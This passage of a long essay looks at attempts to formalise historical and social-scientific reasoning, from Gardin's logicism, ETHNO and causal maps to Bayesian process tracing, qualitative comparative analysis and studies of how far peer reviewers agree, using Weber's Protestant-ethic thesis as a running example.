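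Members of Gardin's school did this with real publications. In *La représentation d'un raisonnement en archéologie*, Lagrange and Monteiro Rodrigues (1994) extracted the steps of the argument from part of a study of the prehistoric origins of the myth of Demeter, the Greek goddess of the harvest. They rewrote the steps as chains of inferences, then turned the chains into facts and rules for an expert system called SNARK. An expert system applies "if … then" rules to a stock of facts, adds each conclusion to the stock, and repeats this until no rule produces anything new. This tests whether the stated facts and rules are enough to reach the author's conclusions. If she relied on something she never stated, the system will not reach them, and somebody has to find what is missing.

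Looking back on such exercises, Gardin thought they had exposed two peculiarities in how his colleagues reasoned. Some steps appeared in only one publication, so nobody could say whether they were generally reliable. In other cases, different scholars, or the same scholar at different times, drew different conclusions from the same premise. Everyone knew that interpretations conflict, but an inventory showed where and how often. In 1987, for example, Lagrange and Renaud combined six expert interpretations in iconography in a single system. Gardin hoped such inventories would encourage scholars to reduce their disagreements. He thought the computer would be most useful as an intelligent partner that compares a scholar's decisions with those of her predecessors and points out inconsistencies and oversights.

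He acknowledged that the findings specialists in Central Asian archaeology regard as established, including his own, owe very little to formal methods. Archaeologists accept an interpretation when its conclusions agree with what they see in the ground and with what they already believe, and they seldom ask how rigorous the tools behind it were.

Gardin's practical argument was that scholars mostly consult publications instead of reading them through, so authors should write them for consultation. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had calculated that a philosopher could hope to read about 2% of the roughly 12,000 articles published in the field each year in English alone. In 2000 the archaeologist Valentine Roux published a 500-page book with a CD-ROM that contained its argument as data and inferences. The publication of the excavations at Rigny in France sets out its argument similarly, as a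 tree of inferences, and Marlet's *Using CRMinf to model the inference process of Rigny's logicist publication* describes how the tree's initial propositions link to a database. A reader who doubts a conclusion can follow the tree down to the evidence for it.

In *Logicism*, Gallay sorts archaeological inferences into levels. The lowest level describes the remains. The next levels cover date and place, then technology and economy, then society and historical events, and the highest covers ideology and symbols. Archaeologists largely agree on how to handle the lower levels, but they disagree more at the higher ones. Gallay concluded that they should probably give up some of their ambitions at the top, especially about religious beliefs and the organisation of society. Weber's argument is almost entirely at those levels. Unlike prehistorians, Weber could read sermons, but Gallay's advice still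 suggests that a logicist rewriting would work best on the parts of history that historians dispute least.

### Gardin's dispute with Passeron

Passeron and Gardin argued about formalisation from 1980 until 2009, though their views were closer at first than they later seemed. In his 1980 doctoral thesis, Passeron criticised what he called illusory methodological aids, including software meant to analyse texts automatically. Plutniak (2017), in *Une contribution archéologique à la théorie des sciences sociales est-elle possible ?*, points out that the thesis used some of Gardin's criticisms of such software. Gardin had proposed testing whether an analyst's categories distinguished between texts, so that the analyst could not leave all responsibility to the machine.

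By 1991, when the thesis had become *Le raisonnement sociologique*, Passeron was criticizing Gardin's work. He discussed it in a chapter on "illusory controls" and attacked a 1987 book on expert systems that Gardin had edited. He placed Gardin in a long line of people who had dreamed of a universal language, including Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages and Leibniz in the seventeenth century. On this view, a program that runs without errors can make an interpretation look tested, even though the run depends on how somebody translated that interpretation into rules.

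Passeron also argued that no formal method could validate the translation. Defining the relation between a natural language and an artificial one inside a formal system requires first formalising the natural language. That formalisation would have its own informal relation to the natural language, which would need formalising too, and so on without end. This is a sound argument that fidelity always needs a human judge. But the same regress applies to the Riemann Hypothesis, and number theorists still agreed that one line of Mathlib meant what Riemann meant. The regress therefore doesn't show that historians can't reach such agreement. To show that, Passeron would need his other argument, about semi-proper names.

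Gardin replied in a 1993 review, "Les embarras du naturel" (roughly, "The troubles with the natural"). Passeron had claimed that sociologists use "natural reasoning", whose meaning they can never completely separate from that of a natural language. Gardin asked what "natural" meant. If it means only that sociologists write in French or English, their reasoning is hardly special, since physicists also need ordinary language, if only to connect their symbols with their experiments. If it means more, Gardin thought, Passeron had not said what. Gardin also found it hard to see how Passeron could recommend a "theoretical language of description" while denying that the human sciences could have a strictly regulated one.

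The review also disputed Passeron's claim that knowledge in the historical sciences doesn't accumulate. The Dead Sea Scrolls had added to what historians knew about the origins of Christianity, and ancient plant remains to what archaeologists knew about the origins of agriculture. New finds keep overturning theories, but each theory has to account for more evidence than the last. On experiments, Gardin accepted in principle that other things are never equal, but thought researchers could treat the context as constant until somebody showed otherwise. He later gave the example of archaeologists who dig at a spot because a theory implies that they will find something there, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Plutniak notes, however, that Gardin claimed to have an abundance of archaeological counterexamples but developed very few of them, and that the 1993 review names no successful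 prediction.

Passeron's account of Gardin's views was out of date. In 1987 Gardin had listed six objections to expert systems that he considered valid, and some of Passeron's criticisms repeated them. Gardin thought these limits applied to scientific reasoning in general, so they couldn't show that the human sciences have their own form of reasoning. Passeron also treated the expert systems and the rewritings as one project, although Gardin had said many times that the steps in a rewriting don't belong to formal logic.

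Even the philosopher Granger, whose theory of proper names Passeron had borrowed, told Gardin in a letter of July 1993, found by Plutniak, that he agreed with most of the review and that Passeron went a little too far in almost rejecting formalism. But twenty years earlier, Granger had warned Gardin that symbolic logic would be a Procrustean bed for the deeper structure of a text.

Both sides appealed to the Swiss logician Jean-Blaise Grize, who studied what he called natural logic. His subject was the arguments that a particular speaker builds in everyday language for a particular audience, unlike mathematical proofs, which have the same force whoever presents them. He called the result a schematisation, a word Gardin adopted for his own diagrams. Passeron cited Grize as having shown that the characteristic moves of natural logic don't reduce to operations of pure logic.

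Grize himself gave more support to Passeron. He accepted that natural logic helps distinguish sociological writing from writing in the natural sciences. He also pointed out a basic difference between his schematisations and Gardin's. The boxes in Gardin's diagrams contain propositions with no speaker, whereas for Grize the content of a judgement is neither true nor false until somebody asserts it.

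A logicist rewriting of Weber may lose the context of the Franklin passages he uses. It would probably put "Franklin held that earning money is a duty" in the database. This comes partly from an essay that Franklin published in 1748 as advice to a young tradesman, "written by an old one". A reader who knows that Franklin enjoyed writing in assumed voices may wonder whether the old tradesman's opinions are Franklin's own. If the database leaves out the speaker and the audience, nobody working from it will think to ask. Gardin could answer that a better entry would solve this, such as "Franklin, in the voice of an old tradesman, advised …". This seems right for most cases, but whoever writes the entry must first notice which circumstances matter.

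Passeron conceded a little when he published a second edition in 2006, describing Gardin's criticisms as fundamental. Plutniak compared the two editions and found that Passeron had left the relevant passages unchanged but had changed the subtitle from "the non-Popperian space of natural reasoning" to "a non-Popperian space of argumentation". He no longer claimed in the subtitle that the historical sciences have their own way of reasoning, only that they have their own way of arguing.

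Passeron and the historian Jacques Revel edited *Penser par cas* (2005), a book about reasoning from single cases. According to a review, *Thinking by cases*, the book allows for partial formalisation with non-monotonic logics, which can mark an inference as normal, possible or exceptional. The formal part is then one stage in a longer argument. Gardin had wanted little more than that from his own rewritings. In 2009 he remarked that Passeron and his various co-authors had kept changing their position.

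### ETHNO and its questions

Gardin's analysts had to find the steps in a text by themselves. In the late 1980s the American sociologist David Heise wrote a program, ETHNO, that takes the analyst through a narrative by asking her questions. He called the method event-structure analysis, and he and William Corsaro used it to model the play routines of children in nursery schools. It works as follows:

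1. The analyst lists the events in the order in which they happened, each as a short phrase about who did what.
2. For each event, ETHNO asks whether it required an earlier one, or something similar to it.
3. From the answers ETHNO draws a diagram with lines running from each event to those that required it. If C required B and B required A, the program assumes that C required A and doesn't ask.
4. ETHNO then goes through the list again and reports any event that breaks its rules.

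One of ETHNO's rules is that an event can't happen until everything it requires has happened. Another is that an event uses up what it required. Suppose an observer in a café records that a customer pays, receives a coffee, and later receives another. If she has answered that receiving a coffee requires paying, ETHNO flags the second coffee because the first used up the payment. She may have missed a second payment, or the café may offer free refills, in which case she can specify that a payment stays in force. She may also decide that the link was wrong. ETHNO reports only that her list and her answers are inconsistent, and she has to find out why.

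The shortcut in the third step saves a lot of work. Without it, a list of 40 events would require 780 questions, one for each pair, and nobody would answer that many with care. Weber's six statements form 15 pairs, but if each statement requires the one before it, five answers are enough to settle the other ten.

The shortcut can also introduce errors, because it assumes that if A requires B and B requires C, then A requires C. The hiker who ducked under a boulder is a counterexample. If an analyst says that his ducking required the boulder and that his survival required the ducking, the diagram will show that his survival required the boulder, and ETHNO never prompts her to check whether that is true. She could avoid this by reading the question strictly and answering that his survival did not require ducking, since people can survive a walk without it. But then ducking would no longer be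 part of the explanation of why he lived.

Suppose a historian using ETHNO on Weber specifies that "a merchant treats profit as his purpose in life" requires "pastors teach that success is a sign of election". If she then enters Jakob Fugger's refusal to retire, which came before Calvin had published anything, as an instance of the first event, the program will report that the event's requirement has not yet been met. This is a real inconsistency that a reader of Weber's book could miss.

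The historian can follow Weber in distinguishing Fugger by entering a separate event for him, "a merchant shows commercial daring", which requires no pastors. This removes the objection, but so would renaming the event only to save the theory, because the program compares the phrases she types and has no independent information about Fugger.

### Griffin's study of a lynching

The best-known historical application of ETHNO is sociologist Larry Griffin's "Narrative, Event-Structure Analysis, and Causal Interpretation in Historical Sociology" (1993). In April 1930 a white mob in Bolivar County, Mississippi, hunted down and killed David Harris, a black tenant farmer who had shot a white tenant farmer dead. Griffin broke the story into short events, from the two men's quarrel to the killing of Harris, and answered ETHNO's questions about them.

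Griffin treated each question as a counterfactual: if the earlier event had not happened, could the later one have happened anyway? This is Weber's test of objective possibility applied to one pair of events at a time, as Griffin noted. He had to decide whether the events in each pair were linked, whereas the author of an ordinary narrative can describe events in order and leave the reader to assume the links. The story of Harris's lynching often didn't contain the answer, so Griffin also drew on what historians knew about race and law in the Mississippi Delta and about other lynchings.

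The hardest decisions of this kind concern things that people did not do. For example, local officers didn't stop the mob. To count this as part of the explanation, Griffin had to judge whether they could have stopped it. The evidence for that comes from elsewhere in the South, where officers sometimes protected prisoners from mobs. He concluded that the lynching resulted from a sequence of actions and failures to act that could have gone differently at several points, and that it did not follow automatically from the shooting. He then redescribed the events in more general terms to compare this lynching with others.

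Griffin was clear that the causal judgements were his own. The program contributed no knowledge of Mississippi, but he valued its relentless questions because they made him justify links he might otherwise have taken for granted. Other historians can dispute a single link in the diagram, which is harder to do with forty pages of prose.

But another historian might think that no officer in Bolivar County would have risked his life or his job for a black prisoner in 1930. She would say that intervention was never a real possibility and leave it out of her diagram. The diagram would then differ from Griffin's on a point that matters a great deal for who was responsible, and ETHNO would accept both. It finds answers that are inconsistent with one another, but false answers can be consistent. Watts's frame problem also arises here, because ETHNO doesn't ask about events that the analyst never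 listed. If she doesn't think of the officers, it won't ask about them.

ETHNO's rules may also be wrong for some histories. By default, an event uses up its prerequisites. This suits payments and children's games better than beliefs, since a sermon can influence a merchant for thirty years. The analyst can override the default for any link, but the more often she does so, the fewer violations the program can find.

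### Abell's comparisons between narratives

Griffin used his own judgement to redescribe his events in general terms. The British sociologist Peter Abell developed a mathematical method for comparing narratives in *The Syntax of Social Life* (1987). He represents a narrative as a network in which people's actions turn one state of affairs into another. An analyst simplifies the network by merging neighbouring actions into larger ones, under rules that preserve the order of what remains. If two different stories reduce to the same simple network, they have the same structure, and the analyst can begin to generalise from them.

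In one town, a pastor advises a weaver, who then works longer hours. In another, a master advises an apprentice, who then starts to save. Both stories reduce to "a person in authority gives advice, and a dependant follows it". A program can confirm that the two reduced networks match, but nearly any two stories will match if enough categories are merged. The program can't check whether putting pastors and masters in the same category was reasonable, and a historian of religion might say that the reduction removed what made the weaver's case interesting.

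### Causal maps, by hand and by language model

All these methods begin with somebody reading the text and listing its claims, which is slow. *Structure of Decision* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues, sets out rules for doing this consistently. Coders record every causal claim in a document as an arrow between two concepts. They mark the arrow with a plus if more of the first concept leads to more of the second, and a minus if it leads to less. The result is a causal map, in which the effect along a path is the product of its signs, so two minuses make a plus. This calculation is easy to automate.

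In Weber's argument, the pastors' teaching reduces spending on luxuries (minus), and such spending reduces capital (minus), so the teaching increases capital along this path. The teaching also increases work (plus), which increases capital (plus), so both paths are positive. If one were positive and the other negative, the map would not determine the overall effect, and a program could warn the author that she needs to say which path is stronger.

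A program can also search the map for loops. Weber quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion produces industry and frugality, that these produce riches, and that riches weaken religion. Only the last link in this loop is negative, so on Wesley's account religious revivals tend to undermine themselves. Axelrod found hardly any loops in the maps of policymakers he studied, although the world presumably contains them. Finding such an omission is useful, but the map records only what the speakers claimed, whether or not it is true.

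Language models can now do much of the coding. In "Causal Micro-Narratives" (2024), Mourad Heddaya and colleagues had people label sentences from old and recent American newspapers for claims about the causes or effects of inflation, then trained several models on the labels. They measured agreement with the human labels by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses claims or flags claims that aren't there. Their best model scored 0.87 at detecting whether a sentence contained such a claim and 0.71 at identifying which cause or effect it named. Many of its errors occurred where the human annotators had disagreed with each other.

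That model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was small even in 2024, so today's models can probably do better. But the task was easier than coding Weber. The researchers had fixed the list of possible causes and effects in advance, each claim was within a single sentence, and newspapers tend to state plainly what they think is driving up prices. Weber's third statement summarises two chapters and does not appear in any single sentence of them.

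Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer applied the approach to scholarship in "Causal Claims in Economics" (2025). They used a language model to extract the claims from more than 44,000 working papers in economics and record the method each paper used to support them. Human coders could not easily have read so many papers. The share of claims that rested on methods designed to identify causes, such as randomised trials, rose from about 4% in 1990 to about 28% in 2020. These shares measure which methods economists use, but a paper can use a respected method badly, as the dispute over distance from Wittenberg suggests.

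A model could also answer ETHNO's questions. It would have far more information about Mississippi than the original program did, and it could propose events that the analyst left out, which would help with the frame problem. But its information about a much-studied case would come partly from the interpretations that the analyst wants to test. A model trained on Weber and a century of commentary may well answer that methodical work required the pastors' teaching, because so many authors have written that it did.

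## Weighing evidence for one explanation against another

A historian answering ETHNO's questions has to say yes or no, but her sources usually make a causal link only more or less likely. Political scientists who study single cases handle this with a method called process tracing. They test an explanation by looking for the traces that each of its steps should have left. If pastors' teaching changed how merchants worked, the teaching should have reached the merchants before the change, and some merchants should have mentioned it. In the most explicit version, which is the closest case-study research comes to a calculation, the researcher assigns a number to each piece of evidence and combines the numbers by a rule of probability.

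### Van Evera's four tests

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts tests by how much passing them strengthens an explanation and how much failing them weakens it.

An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay in contention. For example, a murder suspect who was out of town on the day is innocent, but being in town is only weak evidence of guilt because thousands of other people were there too. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for an explanation. Someone found standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty, but the police catch few murderers that way, so failing the test hardly clears a suspect. A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way, as when a bank's camera has filmed the robber's face. A straw-in-the-wind test shifts opinion only slightly, and passing one gives an explanation suggestive but far from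 definitive support, according to *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014).

Whether the teaching came before the methodical work would be a hoop test for the step from Weber's third statement to his fourth. A smoking gun would be a letter in which a merchant says he rises at four because his profits reassure him about his soul. A copy of Baxter on his shelf would be a straw in the wind. A doubly decisive test is hard to think of, because people's motives leave no record as clear as the bank's film.

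The four tests differ in two probabilities, the chance of passing if the explanation is true and the chance of passing if a rival is true. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a pass. Dividing the two chances of failing gives the ratio for a failure. These figures are illustrative:

| Test | Chance of passing if the explanation is true | Chance of passing if the rival is true | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
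|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hoop | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 40 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 1.24 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99 |

The probabilities can take any value, so there are no sharp boundaries between the tests. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, therefore consider the four names unnecessary. They note that Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4, which they think is too weak to count as a smoking gun.

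### Two historians and the same diaries

Here are two rival explanations of why Puritan merchants worked as they did:

> **Teaching.** They worked methodically because their pastors taught them that success was a sign of election.
>
> **Competition.** They worked methodically because other traders would otherwise have ruined them, and the teaching made no difference.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence, E, on the odds between them:

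> P(Teaching given E) / P(Competition given E) = P(Teaching) / P(Competition) × P(E given Teaching) / P(E given Competition)

In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a historian starts with even odds and has two pieces of evidence. (The numbers here are invented.) First, several merchants' diaries connect the writer's hard work with his hope of salvation. She puts the chance of finding such diaries at 30% if Teaching is true and 5% if Competition is, a ratio of 6. Second, pastors' manuals that urge believers to work hard went through many editions. She puts the chance of this at 80% if Teaching is true and 40% if Competition is, a ratio of 2. Multiplying the even starting odds by 6 and by 2 gives odds of 12 to 1 for Teaching, or a probability of 92% if one of the two explanations must be true.

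A second historian also starts with even odds and accepts that the documents are genuine. But he points out that Puritans often kept diaries to examine their conduct before God, so a diarist would probably describe his work in religious terms whatever made him do it. He puts the probability of the diaries at 30% and 15% under the two explanations, a ratio of 2. He adds that people often buy advice they don't follow, so the manuals are equally probable under both explanations and their ratio is 1. His final odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

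A program can confirm that both calculations are correct, but not whether the diaries should get a 6 or a 2. The historians can see from the numbers exactly where they disagree, and then look for more evidence on that point. If the diarists also attributed their toothaches and the weather to God, the second historian is probably right about the diaries.

Fairfield and Charman, a political scientist and a physicist, offer several rules for choosing the numbers. The researcher should imagine that an explanation is true and ask how surprising the evidence would then be. She should also compare the explanation with specific rivals, because it can be false in countless ways. Suppose detectives find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. If he is innocent, the glove is very unlikely to be there when the only other suspect is a stranger, but it may be quite likely when the only other suspect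 is his bitter ex-wife, who could have planted it.

Testimony shows that a person made a claim, which may or may not be true. A diary shows that a merchant *wrote* that he worked for God. The historian then asks how likely the merchant was to write this under each explanation, given what he had to gain by it.

The hardest rule concerns evidence that is not independent. The first historian can multiply 6 by 2 only if she took the diaries into account when she chose the 2. If the diarists took their phrases from the manuals, she may be counting the manuals twice. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a newspaper prints a story in May, and in December an informant tells a researcher the same story, which he may have read in the newspaper. How much his account adds depends on which explanation is true, because an explanation on which the story is false must also account for how it spread. Fairfield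 and Charman call such reasoning "extremely challenging" and advise researchers to do the best they can.

### The end of a Chilean tax subsidy

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, applied these rules to a real case. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy for the owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had always defended the subsidy, but this time voted to abolish it. During the presidential campaign, after Catholic bishops denounced inequality in Chile, the right's candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed it on the government. President Ricardo Lagos responded by challenging the opposition to help him abolish the subsidy within 24 hours.

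Fairfield, who had done 216 interviews in Chile, argued in 2013 that this public challenge made the right afraid of losing votes. She and Charman compared her explanation with three others. One was that Chile's stable institutions encouraged the parties to reach a consensus. Another was that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose than before, because a 1998 reform had closed the subsidy to newcomers. The third was that parties do what benefits the median voter, the one in the middle of the income range.

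They estimated how probable each of six pieces of evidence was under each explanation. The table gives the resulting likelihood ratios in favour of Fairfield's explanation over each rival.

| Evidence | Over consensus | Over weaker interest | Over median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had repeatedly blocked abolition since 1990 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Lagos and a finance official credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
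| Talks with business in the early 2000s had failed | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Lavín's advisers described the bill in the press as a trap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 |
| All six multiplied | 4 quadrillion | 20 trillion | 330 billion |

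Fairfield and Charman also imagined a sceptical reader who starts by thinking each rival 100,000 times more probable than Fairfield's explanation. After four pieces of evidence, this reader would be 97% sure that Fairfield was right. After all six, the reader would give the closest rival a probability of about one in three million.

The exercise changed Fairfield's view of her own evidence. In 2013 she had used Van Evera's tests and treated what Lagos and the finance official said as strong support. In the new analysis it is the weakest evidence, because the government had a reason to claim credit whichever explanation was true. The right's earlier resistance is stronger evidence than it had seemed, because it is very hard to reconcile with the explanation that institutions produce consensus, when those institutions had not changed. Fairfield saw this by comparing the evidence with specific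 rival explanations, which a researcher could do without any numbers.

The final odds are much harder to believe. Half of the 18 ratios in the table are exactly 1,000, because Fairfield and Charman chose that figure for evidence that strongly favours one explanation. They express ratios in decibels, where 1,000 to 1 is 30 decibels, about the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. People may judge such differences more easily than tiny probabilities, as they argue, but nobody can tell whether a deputy's remark warrants a ratio of 1,000 or 100. Because the ratios for the six pieces of evidence are multiplied together, any exaggeration in them multiplies too.

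They consider raising their lowest probabilities by a factor of 50, for readers who think those probabilities are too low. This can be done roughly by dividing every ratio of 100 or more in the table by 50. The odds favouring Fairfield's explanation over the median-voter explanation then fall from 330 billion to 1 to about 53,000 to 1. This would still convince anyone who started with even odds, but the very sceptical reader would now consider the median-voter explanation about twice as probable as Fairfield's. Few specialists would start out that sceptical, since a large literature argues against simple median-voter models, but the result depends on the inputs far more than a reader would expect from odds in the quadrillions.

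It also depends on the assumption that exactly one of the four explanations is true. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that two causes might have worked together. The right might have given in both because its supporters no longer cared much about the subsidy and because the challenge came at a bad moment. Their list doesn't include combined explanations like this one, so they can't receive any probability, however well they fit the evidence.

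They also checked their own consistency. By the laws of probability, the order in which a researcher considers the evidence can't affect the final odds. They therefore went through the six pieces again in a different order, estimating each probability afresh in light of what came before. They would have accepted a discrepancy of about a factor of two. For some explanations, the two results at first differed by "several orders of magnitude", so they adjusted the numbers in both versions until the two agreed.

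The same two people, one of whom had done the interviews, judged the same six pieces of evidence. Other analysts would presumably differ by at least as much. The later agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because the two analysts adjusted the numbers to agree and kept most of the ratios the same in both versions. But the first mismatch was a real error, and a program could have reported it, although, like ETHNO, it could not have identified which answers were wrong.

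### Zaks's objections

*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) argued that this method, in its current state, introduces more bias than it corrects, and that political scientists could use the time it takes to learn for other things.

One objection is that the probabilities are subjective. Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They think the method is most useful for training researchers' intuition and for showing where two scholars disagree, as with the diaries. The dispute is more about whether readers will remember how arbitrary the numbers are when they see a probability of 99.9%.

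Zaks also questions the claim that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Order doesn't affect the mathematics, but a researcher who has read one striking document may read the next differently. She cites a 1946 paper by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who read people a list of someone's traits. They formed a better impression of the person when the list began with "intelligent" and ended with "envious" than when he reversed it. Fairfield and Charman's first attempt at reordering the evidence suggests that Zaks is right to worry, although their procedure can also reveal the problem.

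Her most serious objection is that Bayes' rule, as Fairfield and Charman use it, requires a list of explanations of which exactly one is true, but historical causes seldom exclude one another. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that the objection confuses causes with explanations. Suppose the police suspect Adam and Bertrand of a murder. Both may have been involved, but at most one of the explanations "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "Bertrand lured the victim to the place where Adam killed him" can be true. They add in a supplement that Bayes' rule is only a rearrangement of the basic rule for the probability that two things are both true, so it can't hold for some kinds of explanation and fail for others.

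This is a good answer in principle, and Zaks accepted the distinction. She then tried the method on the murder. A witness had seen Adam's car near the scene. Credit card receipts placed Bertrand at a restaurant in another part of Los Angeles half an hour before the body was found. Bertrand had also left a voicemail on the victim's phone, asking for some papers to be dropped off near the scene that evening. Zaks gave the three explanations equal starting probabilities, chose likelihoods she considered cautious, and got a probability of 92% for the plot between the two men, even though nothing connected them with each other or either of them with the killing itself.

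This certainty came from the voicemail and the starting odds. She judged the car and the receipts equally probable whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so only the voicemail favored one explanation over the other. She gave it a probability of 60% if there was a plot and 5% if Adam acted alone, making it 12 times as probable under a plot. The starting odds were even, as if murder plots were as common as murders by one person. If she had started out thinking a plot 20 times less probable than his acting alone, Adam acting alone would still have been the more probable explanation, by 20 to 12.

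So the fault lies in the starting odds, not in Bayes' rule. But equal odds are one of the options that Fairfield and Charman recommend to avoid bias. They are risky when somebody has written one explanation to fit the evidence. The plot includes Bertrand luring the victim, which makes the voicemail likely, and equal odds don't lower the plot's starting probability to account for this extra detail. A reader who finds a detailed story more convincing than a bare one makes much the same mistake.

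Zaks had trouble with the likelihoods too. The probability of the restaurant receipts if Bertrand was the killer depends on whether he planned the murder and gave a friend his card to create an alibi. One could treat "Bertrand with a false alibi" as a separate explanation, but there are many such possibilities, and she found no rule in the literature for when to stop adding them. The same problem arises with Weber. A historian can add "both the teaching and competition made merchants work" to her list of explanations. Most historians would probably choose it, and it also fits Weber's word "helps". But the diaries and manuals are about as probable if both causes were at work as if only the teaching was, so she can't use them to decide between the two explanations.

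Supporters of the method answer that it is at least transparent, and that reviewers can catch poor choices. Zaks replied that the reviewers of a study of Chile are mostly experts on Chile, who may not know how to check a Bayesian analysis. This seems a smaller problem than the others. An expert on Chile doesn't need much probability theory to say that a deputy's remark is ten times more probable than Fairfield and Charman think, and software can recalculate the odds. Fairfield and Charman have since expanded their guidelines into a book. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) calls it the first comprehensive approach to formal Bayesian process tracing, but Bennett is not a neutral judge, because he was their co-author in the dispute with Zaks.

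### Qualitative comparative analysis

Process tracing deals mainly with one case at a time. To compare a dozen or more, social scientists often use qualitative comparative analysis, which the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in *The Comparative Method* (1987). In its simplest form, the researcher records whether each case has certain conditions and whether the outcome occurred. A truth table then lists every possible combination of conditions, with the outcomes of the cases that fit each one. If two combinations differ in only one condition and both lead to the outcome, an algorithm simplifies the table by dropping that condition, since it makes no difference there.

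Take four invented cities, and count a city as literate if at least 60% of its people can read:

| City | Calvinist | Literacy | Prosperous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 80% | yes |
| B | yes | 55% | yes |
| C | no | 80% | no |
| D | no | 30% | no |

City A is Calvinist and literate, city B is Calvinist and not literate, and both are prosperous. The algorithm therefore drops literacy and returns "Calvinist" as the condition for prosperity.

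Lowering the threshold to 50% makes city B count as literate, so the table no longer contains a Calvinist city without literacy. The algorithm then has nothing to compare with city A and returns "Calvinist and literate". The cities haven't changed, but a reader would conclude from the first result that literacy didn't matter and from the second that it may have been essential. Researchers can also let the algorithm assume that a Calvinist city without literacy would have prospered, which brings back the first result. That assumption is a judgement about a city that doesn't exist, much like Weber's judgement about a Persian victory at Marathon.

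Later versions of the method allow a city to be partly literate, but the researcher still has to set the thresholds for fully literate, hardly literate and halfway between. In "Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground" (2015), Chris Krogslund and colleagues reran published analyses with small changes to such thresholds and found that the results were often sensitive to them. A program can repeat an analysis with hundreds of thresholds and report which conclusions hold, as researchers do with the number of battle deaths that define a war. A conclusion that holds for every threshold tested may still be wrong if the researcher left an important condition out of the table.

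## How far human experts agree

Thresholds, likelihood ratios and causal diagrams all depend on a researcher's judgement, which other scholars have to check. They do this by refereeing manuscripts, sitting on funding panels, coding the same interviews or reanalysing the same data. On many of these tasks they agree with each other much less than one might expect.

Judges can disagree because some of them made mistakes, perhaps by reading carelessly or trusting a famous name. Careful judges can also disagree because the question has several defensible answers. More training and more judges reduce mistakes, but averaging several defensible answers may produce one that nobody would defend.

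### Referees and the same manuscript

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of how far referees agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Where referees chose between categories, such as "accept" and "reject", the studies mostly reported Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

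Kappa is 1 when referees agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The average kappa was 0.17. If two referees each accept half of all manuscripts, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%.

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts. It averaged 0.34 across studies, so about two-thirds of the variation came from disagreement between referees. The 0.34 is probably too high, because larger studies found less agreement, and giving them more weight lowered the figure to 0.23. Neither the discipline nor hiding the author's name reliably explained the differences between studies.

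Kappa can make referees seem to agree less than they do. Suppose each rejects 90% of manuscripts. With the same kappa of 0.17, they would agree on 85% of them. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes a similar argument about a German medical journal, where an alternative statistic showed substantial agreement about acceptance, though not about rejection. But even when overall agreement is high, referees may disagree about which papers to accept. In the invented example, the second referee would support only about a quarter of the papers that the first wanted to accept.

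In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The intraclass correlation was about 0.26 overall, and it was higher in the humanities than in most other fields. This higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the ratings were more accurate, because referees in a small field may have had similar training.

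Experts in technical subjects also disagree. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of those papers contained theorems, but the committees also had to judge whether the work was new and important, which a proof checker doesn't do.

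None of these figures separates mistakes from defensible differences, but an experiment can, by changing something that shouldn't matter. In "Nobel and Novice" (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent one finance paper by two authors to several hundred referees. Of the referees who saw only the name of Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the name of his little-known co-author. A referee could reasonably give some weight to an author's record, but the text was the same, so much of this difference looks like error.

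### How funding panels define quality

For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of twelve panels that met to debate and award fellowships and grants in the social sciences and humanities in the United States. She also sat in on three of the panels.

The panellists mostly believed in academic excellence and thought they could recognise it, but their disciplines defined it differently. Historians largely agreed on what counts as good work because they shared a respect for careful craft and the use of archives. Economists also agreed with one another and tended to think a proposal's quality was obvious. Literary scholars disagreed about whether quality exists in the work or depends on the reader. Philosophers often thought that only philosophers could judge philosophy, which annoyed the other panellists.

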